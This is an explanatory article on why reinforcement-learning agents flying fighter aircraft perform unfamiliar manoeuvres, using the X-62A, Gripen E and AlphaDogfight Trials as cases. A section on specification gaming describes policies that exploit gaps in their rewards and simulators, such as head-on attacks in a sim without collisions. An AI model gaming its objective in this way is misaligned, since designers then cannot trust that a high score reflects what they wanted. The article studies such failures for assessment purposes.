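# Why AI-flown aircraft manoeuvre differently from human pilots, and how to assess it

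## What a learned flight policy is and how it differs from a pilot or an autopilot

A learned flight policy is a function, usually a neural network, that turns an aircraft's measured state (speed, height, attitude and so on) into control commands. Engineers decide what the policy can sense, what it can command and how to score the result. Training then sets the numbers inside the network and so determines the manoeuvres, which nobody writes in advance. Air forces and manufacturers usually call this kind of software an "AI agent". Such agents have flown full-size fighters since December 2022, and some of their flying has looked odd to the people on board.

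The best-described case is a left turn. In autumn 2025, the US Air Force Test Pilot School's Have Remy project flew agents built with Lockheed Martin on the X-62A, a modified F-16, to see how they evaded simulated missiles. James Wang, a flight test engineer, rode in the front seat with a pilot behind him, and neither was flying the aircraft. To turn left, a pilot banks left and pulls back on the stick. Wang told Aerospace America in 2026 that the agent instead banked right and pushed. The load on the crew went negative, and they floated out of their seats through a big outside turn that became a bunt (a push of the nose down into a descent) and then a dive. Wang called the flight "memorable" and "extremely nauseating".

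Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the same project, told the magazine that the aircraft mostly did what the crews expected, either rolling 180 degrees and pulling or weaving. He said it only sometimes did something that a fighter pilot would not recognise as a missile-evasion technique. OJ Sanchez, who runs Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works division, was more confident, telling reporters that the aircraft's response was "tactically appropriate" (Defense One, 2026). Both men may be right, but their remarks don't show whether the left turn was a good one.

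### How an aircraft turns

A wing produces lift at roughly a right angle to itself. In straight and level flight, the lift points up and balances the weight. To turn, the pilot banks the aircraft, which tilts the lift to one side, and the sideways part of the lift curves the flight path. That leaves less lift to hold the aircraft up, so the pilot also pulls the stick back, which raises the nose relative to the oncoming air and increases the lift.

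Load factor is lift divided by weight, and pilots count it in g. In a level turn at bank angle φ the upward part of the lift must still equal the weight, which gives

$$n = \frac{L}{W} = \frac{1}{\cos\varphi}$$

In a level turn at 60 degrees of bank, the load factor is 2, so everyone on board feels twice as heavy as usual. A level turn at 9 g, about the most an F-16's structure allows, takes roughly 84 degrees of bank.

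Pushing the stick forward reduces lift. If the pilot pushes hard enough, the lift reverses and acts towards the belly of the aircraft, the load factor falls below zero, and the crew rise against their straps. With the right wing down, the reversed lift points down and to the left. This is how the X-62A turned left, a method pilots seldom use.

The flight envelope is the combinations of speed, height, load factor and attitude at which the aircraft may fly. Some of its limits are physical. Below a certain speed the wing cannot make enough lift and stalls, and above a certain load the structure bends or breaks. Other limits are rules set by people, such as a minimum height for a test or a boundary on the map.

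In a modern fighter, flight-control software sits between the stick and the control surfaces. The software treats the pilot's stick movements as requests and translates them into surface movements many times a second, keeping the aircraft stable and reducing any request that would exceed its built-in limits. A learned policy usually takes the pilot's place above this layer. DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, announced that an agent had flown one of the F-16s it is converting into testbeds, and its programme manager stressed that the team had left the jet's core software unchanged. The Swedish Gripen E's avionics similarly keep mission software apart from flight-critical software, so engineers can insert an agent without repeating expensive clearance tests, as Donald (2025) explains in *Sweden Demonstrates Artificial Intelligence in Gripen E Air Combat Trials*.

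Much smaller aircraft follow the same pattern. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Maneuver Control of a Variable-Pitch MAV* (2025) describes a miniature aircraft in which a neural network sits above a conventional controller that tracks rates of rotation, and a further layer distributes power. The X-62A has an unusual extra layer of software that, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), can make the jet respond like a different aircraft, such as an MQ-20 drone.

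This layering makes the source of a strange manoeuvre easier to find. If the lower layers are working, they only carry out the policy's commands, so the strangeness comes from those commands.

### Autopilot, pilot and policy

A conventional autopilot follows laws that an engineer wrote. A simple one for holding height might set the pitch angle it commands to

$$\theta_{\text{cmd}} = K_1\,(h_{\text{target}} - h) - K_2\,\dot{h}$$

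where h is the height, ḣ the rate of climb, and K₁ and K₂ are constants that the engineer chose. Anyone with the formula can work out in advance what the autopilot will command at a given height and rate of climb. Laws of this sort can also govern violent manoeuvres. The automatic ground-collision avoidance system on the F-16 compares the aircraft's path with the terrain and, when it predicts an impact, rolls the wings level and pulls up, as Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe. Its timing may startle a pilot. The manoeuvre itself will not, because it is always the same one.

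A trained pilot is far less predictable than an autopilot, but pilots share a repertoire of named techniques, such as the roll-and-pull that Wu expected to see. Instructors teach these techniques and grade pilots on how well they fly them. A pilot who improvises mostly combines familiar techniques and can explain afterwards what they were trying to do.

Reinforcement learning, the usual way to train a policy for this kind of flying, starts from neither a formula nor a repertoire. It is a loop, and in flying it runs mostly in simulation:

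1. At time step t the policy receives the state sₜ, such as the aircraft's speed, height and attitude and the position of a threat.
2. It outputs an action aₜ, such as a demand for a roll rate and a load factor.
3. The simulator works out what the aircraft and everything around it do next, and returns a new state sₜ₊₁ together with a number, the reward rₜ₊₁.
4. The loop repeats until the run ends, and the training algorithm then adjusts the network so that actions which led to more reward become more likely in similar states.

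What training tries to raise is the return, which is the sum of all later rewards with distant ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k+1}$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for about 37% of the same reward now. A policy can therefore trade a small immediate loss, such as a loss of speed or height, for a larger gain a few seconds later.

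Suppose an evasion agent earns +1 if the missile misses and −1 if it hits. This reward doesn't depend on which way the aircraft banks, so a left turn flown by pulling and one flown by pushing earn the same return if both defeat the missile. Training will favour pulling, which is what a pilot would do, only if the designers add a reward term for it or the physics makes it more effective.

The agents on real fighters use much richer inputs than this toy example. Centaur, which the German company Helsing built and Saab flew on the Gripen E, takes in the aircraft's own sensor data, a fused picture of the situation from other aircraft, the mission plan and the rules of engagement. *AI on wings*, a set of Saab slides (Nilsson, 2025), lists its outputs as navigation and manoeuvring, target engagement and communication. Helsing delivered a new version about once a week after three or four days of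 training, and each version had some 30 years of simulated flying behind it. *AI agent completes air combat test flight on Gripen E fighter* (Taylor, 2025) reports that Helsing trained Centaur by self-play, in which its simulated opponents were versions of itself. Unlike a pilot, an agent trained this way has had no instructors or squadron colleagues to pick up habits from.

People still shape the policy through the choices they make before training starts. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, presents a simulated F-16 in which researchers can easily change what the agent observes, what it can command and what task it has. In DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, which put agents into dogfights on the X-62A, all three were fixed for the teams. A policy also does not have to keep learning in flight. AFRL describes engineers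 on the X-62A flying an agent, updating it on the ground with the flight data and flying the new version within hours.

### Which aircraft AI agents have flown

By late 2026 agents had flown three kinds of full-size fighter, each with a pilot on board. The X-62A has the longest record. It made 12 flights against simulated opponents in December 2022. In 2023 it fought mock dogfights with crewed F-16s, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to Kohler's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024). The missile-evasion flights followed in 2025. In a more recent experiment, the jet used live data from an infrared sensor to fly 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The VENOM programme's converted F-16s began flying at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in June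 2026. An agent first controlled one in July, and the pilot can take back control with a switch, according to DVIDS's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026). Saab says the Gripen E made three flights with Centaur between 28 May and 3 June 2025. On the third, the Gripen E faced a crewed Gripen D beyond visual range with simulated weapons, at varied distances, speeds and angles, according to TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025). On 3 November 2026 Saab announced flights with its own agents, according to RBC-Ukraine.

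Accounts of the Centaur flights conflict on whether the agent controlled the aircraft directly. Donald and Taylor both report that the pilot handed control to the agent. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with 'Centaur'* reports that the first two flights took place "via a simulator" and that a pilot followed the agent's commands in the third. Saab's own slides date the lift-off to 28 May and describe an aircraft in controlled airspace, which makes Donald and Taylor's version more likely.

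These agents were not necessarily all learned policies, because "AI agent" can also mean software that follows rules its programmers wrote, or software that combines such rules with a learned policy. The evidence is strongest for Centaur, since both Saab and Helsing name reinforcement learning. Kohler describes the autonomy in the 2023 dogfights as "machine-learning-based" but doesn't name the method. The Have Remy agents trained on randomised simulations, according to Wang, and on billions of simulated missions, according to Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026). That looks very much like reinforcement learning, though neither account uses the term.

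It is harder to tell whether Saab's own agents are learned policies. Airforce Technology reports that they refine their decisions against defined objectives over many simulated hours, but the company mentions only "various techniques" in its statement in the Swedish outlet Dagens PS. It is also unclear from the announcements of the infrared intercepts and the VENOM flights whether learned policies flew those aircraft. It seems reasonable to count the X-62A and the Gripen E as aircraft that learned policies have flown, and to treat VENOM as unconfirmed.

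### Four different complaints about a manoeuvre

When a crew reports that the agent did something odd, they may be making any of four complaints, which call for different responses.

The manoeuvre may be unfamiliar, meaning that pilots qualified on the aircraft would not have expected it in that situation. Wang's left turn was plainly unfamiliar in this sense, which does not imply that it was a good or bad turn.

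A manoeuvre may be unsafe in that it breaks a stated limit, such as a maximum load factor or a minimum height, whether or not a pilot would fly it. Singletary and colleagues tested a protective system on the X-62A over five flights by having a human pilot make inputs intended to break limits on g, height and position. Without the system, those inputs would have led to unsafe flying with no learned policy involved. Familiar flying also kills people. Collision with the ground is the leading cause of death in F-16s, partly because pilots can lose consciousness in high-g manoeuvres.

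A manoeuvre is mistaken when it comes from a fault or gap in the training, the simulator or the sensors and does nothing for the task. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) gives an example. In training, each run stopped when the interceptor reached its target. In real flight, the target was only a point in the software, so the aircraft flew straight through it and kept going. In three of six engagements, it then manoeuvred aggressively to bring the target back into view. Turning back might be right after a miss, but here the interception was already over, and training had never scored what the aircraft did after reaching the target.

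Finally, a policy can maximise its reward with a manoeuvre that its designers did not intend. For example, an air-combat agent that loses points when it is shot down and gains nothing for winning could learn to turn round and fly away at the start of every fight. Any pilot would recognise that manoeuvre, it breaks no limit, and the simulator is accurate, so the fault lies in the scoring. A real case that comes close is the agent that won the AlphaDogfight Trials, DARPA's simulated dogfighting contest of 2020. It took head-on gun shots of a kind that training rules forbid human pilots to take.

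Several of these labels can apply to one manoeuvre, but knowing that the left turn was unfamiliar is little help in deciding whether the others apply. Wang mentioned no broken limit, which is weak evidence that the turn was safe. To find out whether it was mistaken, an engineer would have to replay it and see whether it helped against the missile. Whether it went against the designers' intent depends on whether they minded negative g and whether they had put that into the reward.

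## Predicting manoeuvres from the objective

An assessor can start before any flight by reading the reward function and working out which manoeuvres would score well under it. This requires some arithmetic and a sense of what pilots care about that the function leaves out. The assessor then has a list of manoeuvres to look for in simulation, some of which the policy will never fly.

The best public material to practise on comes from DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials of 2019 and 2020. It includes the contest's scoring rule and one finalist's full set of rewards. Agents have since flown real fighters, including the X-62A and Gripen E, but the accounts of those flights contain nothing as detailed.

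### The tactic that won the AlphaDogfight Trials

Eight teams built agents to fly a simulated F-16 in close-range, gun-only fights against a single opponent. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulation and ran the contest. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) reports that on the last day an agent from Heron Systems, a small company, beat Lockheed Martin's agent by 16 kills to 4, and then beat an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger by 5 to 0.

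Heron's agent, Falco, won most of its fights by turning towards its opponent at once, flying straight at it while firing and veering off at the last moment. The Center for Public Integrity reported that Falco sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision, and counted 213 kills against 16 losses in its fights with other agents.

In training, pilots must stay 500 feet apart and may not face off directly. Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans* gives the second rule as a 135-degree limit on the angle of a gunshot, where 0 is from directly behind and 180 is head-on. The rules are there to prevent accidents, but one reason for them also holds in war. A pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage, as the Center for Public Integrity mentions. Pilots are taught to get behind an opponent and stay there. Fighter pilots told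 researchers at the Georgia Tech Research Institute, another of the eight teams, that this is critical (GTRI, 2020).

Nobody at Heron programmed the head-on attack. Brett Darcey, the company's vice president, said in Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020) that the reward was very simple and depended mainly on the target's distance and its angle from the aircraft's nose.

### What the scoring rule rewards

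The simulation had no bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a narrow cone, one degree either side of the nose, at a distance d of between 500 and 3,000 feet. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, who built Lockheed Martin's agent, give the damage per second as

$$D(d) = \frac{3000 - d}{2500}, \qquad 500 \le d \le 3000 \text{ ft}$$

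and zero at any other distance. An agent lost if its health ran out or if it went below 1,000 feet, a limit that pilots call the hard deck. After 300 seconds the fight was a draw.

Pope and colleagues do not list collision among the ways a fight can end. Aviation Week reports that the simulation left out the 500-foot safety bubble, and quotes Daniel Javorsek, DARPA's programme manager, as saying that both aircraft "routinely" broke the training limits. Under the published rules, then, an agent was not penalised for passing 100 feet from its opponent.

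The next step is to work out what a head-on pass is worth. If the two aircraft close at a steady speed v and the aim is perfect, the total damage is

$$\frac{1}{v}\int_{500}^{3000} \frac{3000-d}{2500}\,\mathrm{d}d = \frac{1250}{v}$$

At a closing speed of 1,600 feet per second, or about 470 knots for each aircraft, the pass lasts 1.56 seconds and does 0.78 of damage. Pope and colleagues don't say how much health an aircraft starts with. If it is 1, a single pass at this speed falls just short of a kill and two are more than enough. Below 1,250 feet per second, one perfect pass would be enough. Sandboxx News' *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight* describes Falco wearing Banger down over a series of merges (moments when two fighters meet and pass), which fits a fight that takes more than one pass to win.

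The textbook alternative is to hold a steady position 1,500 feet behind the opponent. From there, the agent does 0.6 damage per second and finishes the fight in 1.7 seconds, with no return fire. But it must first reach that position against an opponent who is turning just as hard, whereas a head-on pass is available almost from the start.

In a head-on pass the opponent can shoot back, so the tactic favours whichever agent aims better. The margin for error is small, because at 500 feet the cone reaches only about 9 feet either side of its centre line. Ben Bell, Heron's lead developer, told Aviation Week that Falco won many of its fights with Lockheed Martin's agent in the fractions of a second when the other aircraft's nose drifted off target. He attributed Falco's precision to smooth control, saying it issued about ten commands a second while many competitors seemed to issue 50.

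It also matters how the reward weighs a kill against a loss. Suppose that a kill is worth +1, losing one's own aircraft costs w, and breaking off is worth 0. An attack with a probability p of success is then worthwhile if

$$p - w(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{w}{1+w}$$

Bell told Sandboxx News that Heron gave equal weight to doing damage and avoiding it, and that the agent would take a 51% chance of a kill at the merge. This matches the formula with w = 1. If the designers had valued their own aircraft at ten times the opponent's, the agent would have needed a 91% chance. Bell said Heron could adjust the agent to put more weight on its own safety.

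The 500-foot rule would have changed the contest much more. An aircraft that has to open a 500-foot gap alone by turning at 9 g needs about 1.9 seconds, during which the pair close by about 3,000 feet. It would have to turn away just as its opponent came into range. Human pilots who train under this rule therefore get almost no practice at the attack that won the contest. Banger similarly told Aviation Week that the rules had built habits into him that the agent could exploit.

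### How far ahead the policy looks

The discount factor can reverse the ranking of two manoeuvres. If a policy makes f decisions a second, a reward t seconds away is multiplied by γ^(ft). In the earlier example, the reward is ten seconds away and γ = 0.99, so it keeps 37% of its value at ten decisions a second but only about 0.7% (0.99⁵⁰⁰) at 50.

The table compares starting a perfect head-on pass now with taking ten seconds to reach a position 1,500 feet behind the opponent. It assumes that damage is the only reward, that full health is 1 and that the opponent never hits back.

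| Discounting | Head-on pass now | Tail position after 10 s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 0.99, 10 decisions a second | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| 0.99, 50 decisions a second | 0.47 | 0.004 |

Without discounting, the patient manoeuvre is better. With discounting at 50 decisions a second, the head-on pass is worth about a hundred times as much as the patient manoeuvre, even though the aircraft and the opponent are the same. Speeding up the control loop without changing the discount factor γ therefore makes the policy favour earlier rewards more strongly. To keep the discounting per second the same when going from 10 to 50 decisions a second, an engineer has to raise γ from 0.99 to 0.99^(1/5), or about 0.998.

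Pope and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, at 50 decisions a second, for the policies that flew their aircraft. A reward therefore lost half its value with every 1.4 seconds of delay, so these policies could hardly have learned to work their way behind an opponent from a reward for damage ten seconds later. One of them still learned to do it because it was rewarded for good position at every step.

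Adding extra rewards like these is called reward shaping. An untrained agent rarely does damage, and it may never point its nose at an opponent for long enough to score, in which case it can't learn which actions score. Shaping gives it other rewards to learn from until it can. It also gives the designers a lot of influence over how the aircraft flies.

### Three policies with three rewards

Lockheed Martin's agent had three separately trained flying policies and a selector network that chose between them ten times a second. The rewards used two angles. The track angle is zero when the agent's nose points at the opponent. The adverse angle is zero when the agent is directly behind the opponent and 180 degrees when it is directly in front.

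| Term | Control zone policy | Aggressive shooter | Conservative shooter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Up to +1 for pointing at the opponent from behind, −1 for being in front of it | None | None |
| Track angle | Only as part of position | 0 when on target, falling to −1 when pointing away | Same as aggressive shooter |
| Closing speed | Reward for closing from behind | None | None |
| Opponent in the gun cone | +3 | +2 at 2,900 ft, rising to +4 at 1,000 ft | +3 |
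| Own aircraft in the opponent's cone | −3 | −2 at 4,100 ft, growing to −4 at 400 ft | −3 |
| Low height | Up to −4 | Up to −4 | Up to −4 |
| Too close | Up to −2, only from behind | None | None |

The signs in the paper's printed formulas contradict its descriptions for two of these terms, being shot and getting too close. The table follows the descriptions.

A list of terms is hard to judge by eye, so the assessor should add them up for situations that a pilot would recognise. At 2,000 feet, with steady distance in the tail position and plenty of height, the reward at each decision comes to:

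| Situation at 2,000 ft | Control zone policy | Aggressive shooter | Conservative shooter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the opponent and on target | +4 | +2.9 | +3 |
| Head-on, only the agent on target | +2 | +2.9 | +3 |
| Head-on, both on target | −1 | −0.2 | 0 |

The control zone policy scores best when it is behind its opponent. For the two shooters, a head-on shot that draws no return fire is worth as much as a shot from behind, so their only reason to take the time to get behind the opponent is to avoid return fire. Pope and colleagues report that the shooters, whose reward ignored the adverse angle, did learn to attack from all sides, including head-on. The complete agent also took shots from the front and side when it beat a graduate of the F-16 instructor course 5–0.

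This was not a controlled experiment. Every training fight for the shooters began with one aircraft in the other's firing zone, whereas half of the control zone policy's fights began from random positions. Both aircraft in the shooters' fights also had ten times the normal health. These differences may also have encouraged head-on shots. But Heron's reward was also based on track angle and distance, and its agent also attacked head-on, so the prediction has held for two teams working separately in the same simulator.

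The formulas also help explain how Lockheed Martin lost the final. Pope and colleagues noticed that their agent seemed to break off its attack inside 800 feet while Heron's kept attacking. They suspect that the tenfold health in training had taught it to give up immediate hits for a better position later. They also blame its lack of information about its opponent's health for its failure to turn near-victories into wins.

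There is a simpler candidate in the reward itself. At short range the payment for a hit is multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(d-1000)/50}}$$

which is 0.5 at 1,000 feet and only 0.02 at 800 feet. The penalty for being hit stays close to full strength down to 500 feet. So inside 800 feet the agent earned almost nothing for hitting and still paid for being hit, although under the contest's rule this was where shots did the most damage. An agent that breaks off at 800 feet gives up 23% of the damage from a perfect head-on pass. That may well have mattered, since Heron's agent often finished these fights with little health left. Anyone who had plotted the training reward and the scoring rule on the same axes could have spotted the mismatch before the final.

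The conservative shooter earned the same reward for a hit from 2,700 feet as for one from 1,200 feet, where damage builds up six times as fast. None of the published reward formulas includes a bonus for winning. In the final, Lockheed Martin's agent scored 7% more shots than Heron's, but from further away, so each did less damage on average.

Such predictions can also fail. The selector earned a reward of 5 for a hit and lost at most 4 for flying low, which would suggest an agent that chases shots dangerously close to the hard deck. But the version Lockheed Martin entered never lost by going below the hard deck in 300 evaluation fights. This is probably because doing so ended the fight, and with it all further reward, and because each flying policy had already learned to keep clear of it.

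### Why the reward is not enough to predict the manoeuvre

A reward usually makes several manoeuvres worthwhile, and which of them the policy learns depends partly on its opponents. Heron trained Falco in a league of 102 agents with different rewards and ways of controlling the aircraft. Darcey told Overt Defense he thinks that as the agents mastered ordinary dogfighting, they became hard to hit from behind and more fights ended in draws. In his account, the agents that had discovered the head-on shot ranked highest.

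The head-on attack had been worth a lot under the scoring rule from the beginning, but it became the winning tactic only once the others stopped working. When Banger or Lockheed Martin's agent declined the head-on pass, Falco could still use its earlier tactic of getting behind the opponent and shooting. An assessor who had watched only those fights would have thought Falco flew much like a human pilot.

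An assessor can use the reward to predict which kinds of manoeuvre will be common, but not how a single fight will go. Pope and colleagues found that rounding differences between graphics processors could turn a win into a loss.

### What happens when something costs nothing

Heron's agent passed close to its opponents because its objective didn't penalise closeness. *An Aircraft Upset Recovery System with Reinforcement Learning* (Demir, Cilan and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect with pilot comfort and the control surfaces. It describes a policy trained in simulation for a jet trainer. The system is meant to return the aircraft to level flight when a pilot who has lost control or become disoriented presses a button.

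The team's first reward had one term for bringing the bank angle to zero and another for levelling the flight path. The policy learned to recover, but its control commands oscillated. The reward did not account for how much the controls moved, so the team added a penalty for changing the commands quickly. This smoothed the flying, but when they set the penalty too high, the policy stopped acting at all.

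The team then noticed that the policy often exposed the pilot to negative g, which the objective also did not penalise. They changed the training so that a run ended whenever the load fell below −2 g. From a nose-up start, the earlier policy had rolled upright and lowered the nose at the same time, which produced the negative g. The new policy kept the aircraft banked past 90 degrees until the flight path was level before rolling upright. From a nose-down start, the manoeuvre hardly changed, because negative g had never been useful there.

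The −2 g limit may not explain all of this, because the same revision also rewarded the policy for correcting the flight path before the bank angle, which could have produced the new order of events by itself. The sequence is still good evidence that a policy will use whatever its reward does not penalise, but only where doing so helps. A missing penalty is therefore most likely to show up in particular starting conditions, and the assessor should identify those in which the unpenalised behaviour would be useful.

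### Specification gaming, or exactly what was asked for

Researchers use the terms specification gaming and reward hacking for a policy that scores well without doing what its designers wanted. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of surprising behaviour from across machine learning and distinguishes two ways a policy can do this. It may satisfy a badly chosen reward as written, or it may break a constraint that the designers believed the training environment imposed. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example of the first, in which a drone rewarded for providing coverage hovers near its users while its battery runs dangerously low.

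The textbook also gives a formal definition, which it credits to Skalse and colleagues. A reward is hackable if optimising it can lower the true reward, meaning the one that captures what the designers really want. In symbols, with J for the expected return, there are two policies π and π′ such that

$$J_{\text{trained}}(\pi') > J_{\text{trained}}(\pi) \quad\text{but}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

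By this test nobody can call a manoeuvre gaming until someone has written down the true objective, at least roughly.

DeMay and colleagues, who ran the AlphaDogfight contest, attribute much of the risk to reward shaping. They warn that shaped rewards tend to encourage behaviour that is unintended or against the spirit of the game. They add that shaping can keep an agent from finding the best policy, because the developer has specified part of the solution in advance. They preferred to train their own agents with a curriculum, which starts with an easy version of the task and moves towards the real one as the agent improves.

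Lockheed Martin's experience supports part of this warning. The gun reward that faded at short range was a shaping choice, and it worked against the contest's scoring. But shaping also helped the team. A selector trained on the two gun terms alone won 91 more fights than it lost over 300 fights. The team restored the track-angle and height terms in two later versions with the same flying policies, and the margins rose to 119 and 126. The team had also changed the mix of starting positions, so the shaping terms may not account for the whole gain.

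The contest's own damage rule rewarded the head-on attack, so an agent trained by curriculum on the score alone would have had the same incentive to use it. Shaping doesn't explain the attack itself, because the most heavily shaped of Lockheed Martin's policies was the one with an incentive to avoid it.

The attack was also arguably a legitimate tactic rather than an exploit, since the contest scored damage and Heron's agent did more of it than anyone else's. Banger himself told Aviation Week that he would "love" an autonomous aircraft to take the head-on shot in real combat. Dharna and colleagues compare cases like this with Move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo program played in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move broke a convention that players learn as children, and some observers thought the operator had made a mistake. It helped to win the game, and strong players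 now treat the idea as part of Go. Dharna and colleagues argue that the same optimisation produces both discoveries and exploits.

The comparison with Go is limited because AlphaGo trained under the complete rules of the game, so a move that won in training would also win in a real game. The simulated dogfight left out collisions and wreckage, and it gave each agent its opponent's exact position. After the contest, Javorsek expressed concern in The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020) that the agent might have been exploiting "some weird digital artifact" that nobody had considered.

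The head-on attack made sense under the contest's conditions, but the results don't show whether it would be a good tactic for a real F-16. To find out, a team would have to add collisions and debris to the simulator, degrade the position data and decide how much its own aircraft is worth. If the agent still flew head-on at its opponents after that, the case for the tactic would be much stronger.

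### A checklist for reading a reward

Four questions cover most of what an assessor needs to ask.

1. What does the policy earn reward for? Add up the terms in a few situations that pilots know, and plot the total against the real measure of success. Simulators can make this easier. *BVR Sim* (2026), an open air-combat simulator, reports each reward term separately so that engineers can plot it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends logging the real measures of the task apart from the reward, which would expose an agent that scores many hits and does little damage. Then compare the sizes of the terms. In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the designers set the penalties so that an aircraft that shoots down two opponents and then leaves the permitted area still ends up with a negative total. It is worth doing that sum for every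 limit that matters.

2. What is free? Go through the things that a pilot would try to save, such as height, speed, fuel, smooth control, distance from other aircraft and the crew's comfort. If the reward has no term for one of them, look for situations in which spending it would help, and expect the policy to spend it there.

3. What is missing from the simulation? List the ways in which a real flight can end badly and check that each one also ends the simulated flight or costs the policy something. *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Pursuit-Lock-Launch Missions* (2024) withholds its success reward when the opponent goes down by ramming. That removes the prize for ramming, but it is weaker than a penalty for the collision. Check what the policy can observe as well, since it can't respond to an opponent's health, or to a limit, that is absent from its inputs. Ask too which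 opponents it trained against.

4. How far ahead does the policy look? Convert the discount factor into seconds, for which the assessor needs the decision rate as well as γ, and compare the answer with how long the manoeuvre takes. Demir and colleagues used a discount of 0.9, under which a reward 20 decisions away keeps about 12% of its value. At 50 decisions a second that is less than half a second of flying, and at one decision a second it is 20 seconds. If the benefit of the manoeuvre that a pilot would choose arrives after most of the reward has been discounted away, expect the policy to choose something quicker unless a shaping term pays it along the way.

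## Predicting manoeuvres from the physics of flight and the absence of a pilot's body

Even when the reward is well chosen, an AI's flying can surprise a pilot for two reasons. First, when time is short and the controls have limits, the quickest manoeuvre often uses full control in one direction and then in the other. Second, pilots avoid some efficient manoeuvres because of their effects on the body or the view from the cockpit. Those effects don't influence a policy unless its designers include them in the reward or the simulation.

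### Why the fastest manoeuvre uses full control

Suppose an aircraft must roll through an angle D and stop there. Its controls can produce a roll acceleration of up to a in either direction, and for simplicity the air does not resist the roll. The fastest way is to accelerate fully for half the angle and brake fully for the other half. Each half takes √(D/a), so the whole roll takes

$$T_{\text{fast}} = 2\sqrt{\frac{D}{a}}$$

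A gentler roll minimises effort, measured as the square of the acceleration added up over time. The acceleration starts at a and falls in a straight line to −a at the end:

$$u(t) = a\left(1 - \frac{2t}{T}\right)$$

Integrating this twice gives D = aT²/6, so

$$T_{\text{gentle}} = \sqrt{\frac{6D}{a}} \approx 1.22\,T_{\text{fast}}$$

With roll acceleration limited to 360 degrees per second squared, a fast 90-degree roll takes 1.00 seconds and a gentle one takes 1.22 seconds. The gentle roll needs 41% as much effort, but the fast one will still score higher if the reward depends on time and not on effort.

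Pontryagin's maximum principle, a result from the 1950s, shows why. It attaches a price to each part of the aircraft's state, which measures how much a small change in that part would help the rest of the manoeuvre. At every moment, the best control is the one that maximises a quantity called the Hamiltonian. For a roll at rate ω, with a price p₁ on the angle and p₂ on the rate, this is

$$H = p_1\,\omega + p_2\,u - 1, \qquad |u| \le a$$

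The control u appears only in the term p₂u, so the maximum is at one end of the range, with u = a when p₂ is positive and u = −a when it is negative. Engineers call this bang-bang control. The principle also requires p₁ to stay constant and p₂ to change at the rate −p₁. Plotted against time, p₂ is therefore a straight line, which crosses zero at most once, so the control switches at most once.

Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, set out the conditions for the general case. The control must have limits, and its effect on the motion must be proportional to its size. The price that multiplies the control must not stay at zero for any length of time, because the principle then leaves the control undetermined. The result also depends on whether the objective includes a cost for using the controls:

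| Cost of using the controls | Best control |
|---|---|
| None | Full one way or full the other |
| Proportional to the size of the input | Full one way, zero, or full the other way |
| Proportional to the square of the input | Usually somewhere in between |

Rolling fits these conditions fairly well, but pulling doesn't. The drag that comes with lift grows roughly with the square of the load factor, so the aircraft loses speed in a hard pull. If it will need that speed later, a policy can earn more reward by pulling less than it could, even if the reward doesn't penalise control inputs. An assessor should expect full roll inputs more often than full pulls.

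The theory also assumes a perfect model of the aircraft. Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, tested what happens when the model is imperfect. They computed the fastest trajectory for a racing drone and had a conventional controller follow it in simulation from 50 starting positions. With small random changes to thrust and drag, the drone averaged 4.92 seconds a lap but completed only 44% of its runs. In a more realistic simulator it completed none, because a drone that is already using all its thrust has none left to correct an error. A learned policy was slower in the first simulator, at 5.14 seconds, but completed every run in both. So learned policies may well fly close to the aircraft's limits but not constantly at them.

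### Extreme commands that serve no purpose

Seyde and colleagues found that trained policies do tend towards bang-bang control. They compared ordinary policies, which could command any value within the limits, with policies that could command only the two extremes. They used four training algorithms and simulated tasks such as walking and balancing a pole. The restricted policies generally did about as well, and on several tasks the ordinary policies also ended up using mostly the extremes. In a pole task that penalised control, the ordinary policy used full commands to swing the pole up and then near-zero commands to balance it.

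Policies also learn extreme commands where the theory gives no reason for them. In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) gave agents a task with no inertia, in which the best command was equal to the distance from the target. The agents instead learned to give nearly full commands in one direction or the other, and their commands oscillated as they tried to stay on target. The researchers suspect that agents pick up this behaviour early in training and then fail to unlearn it.

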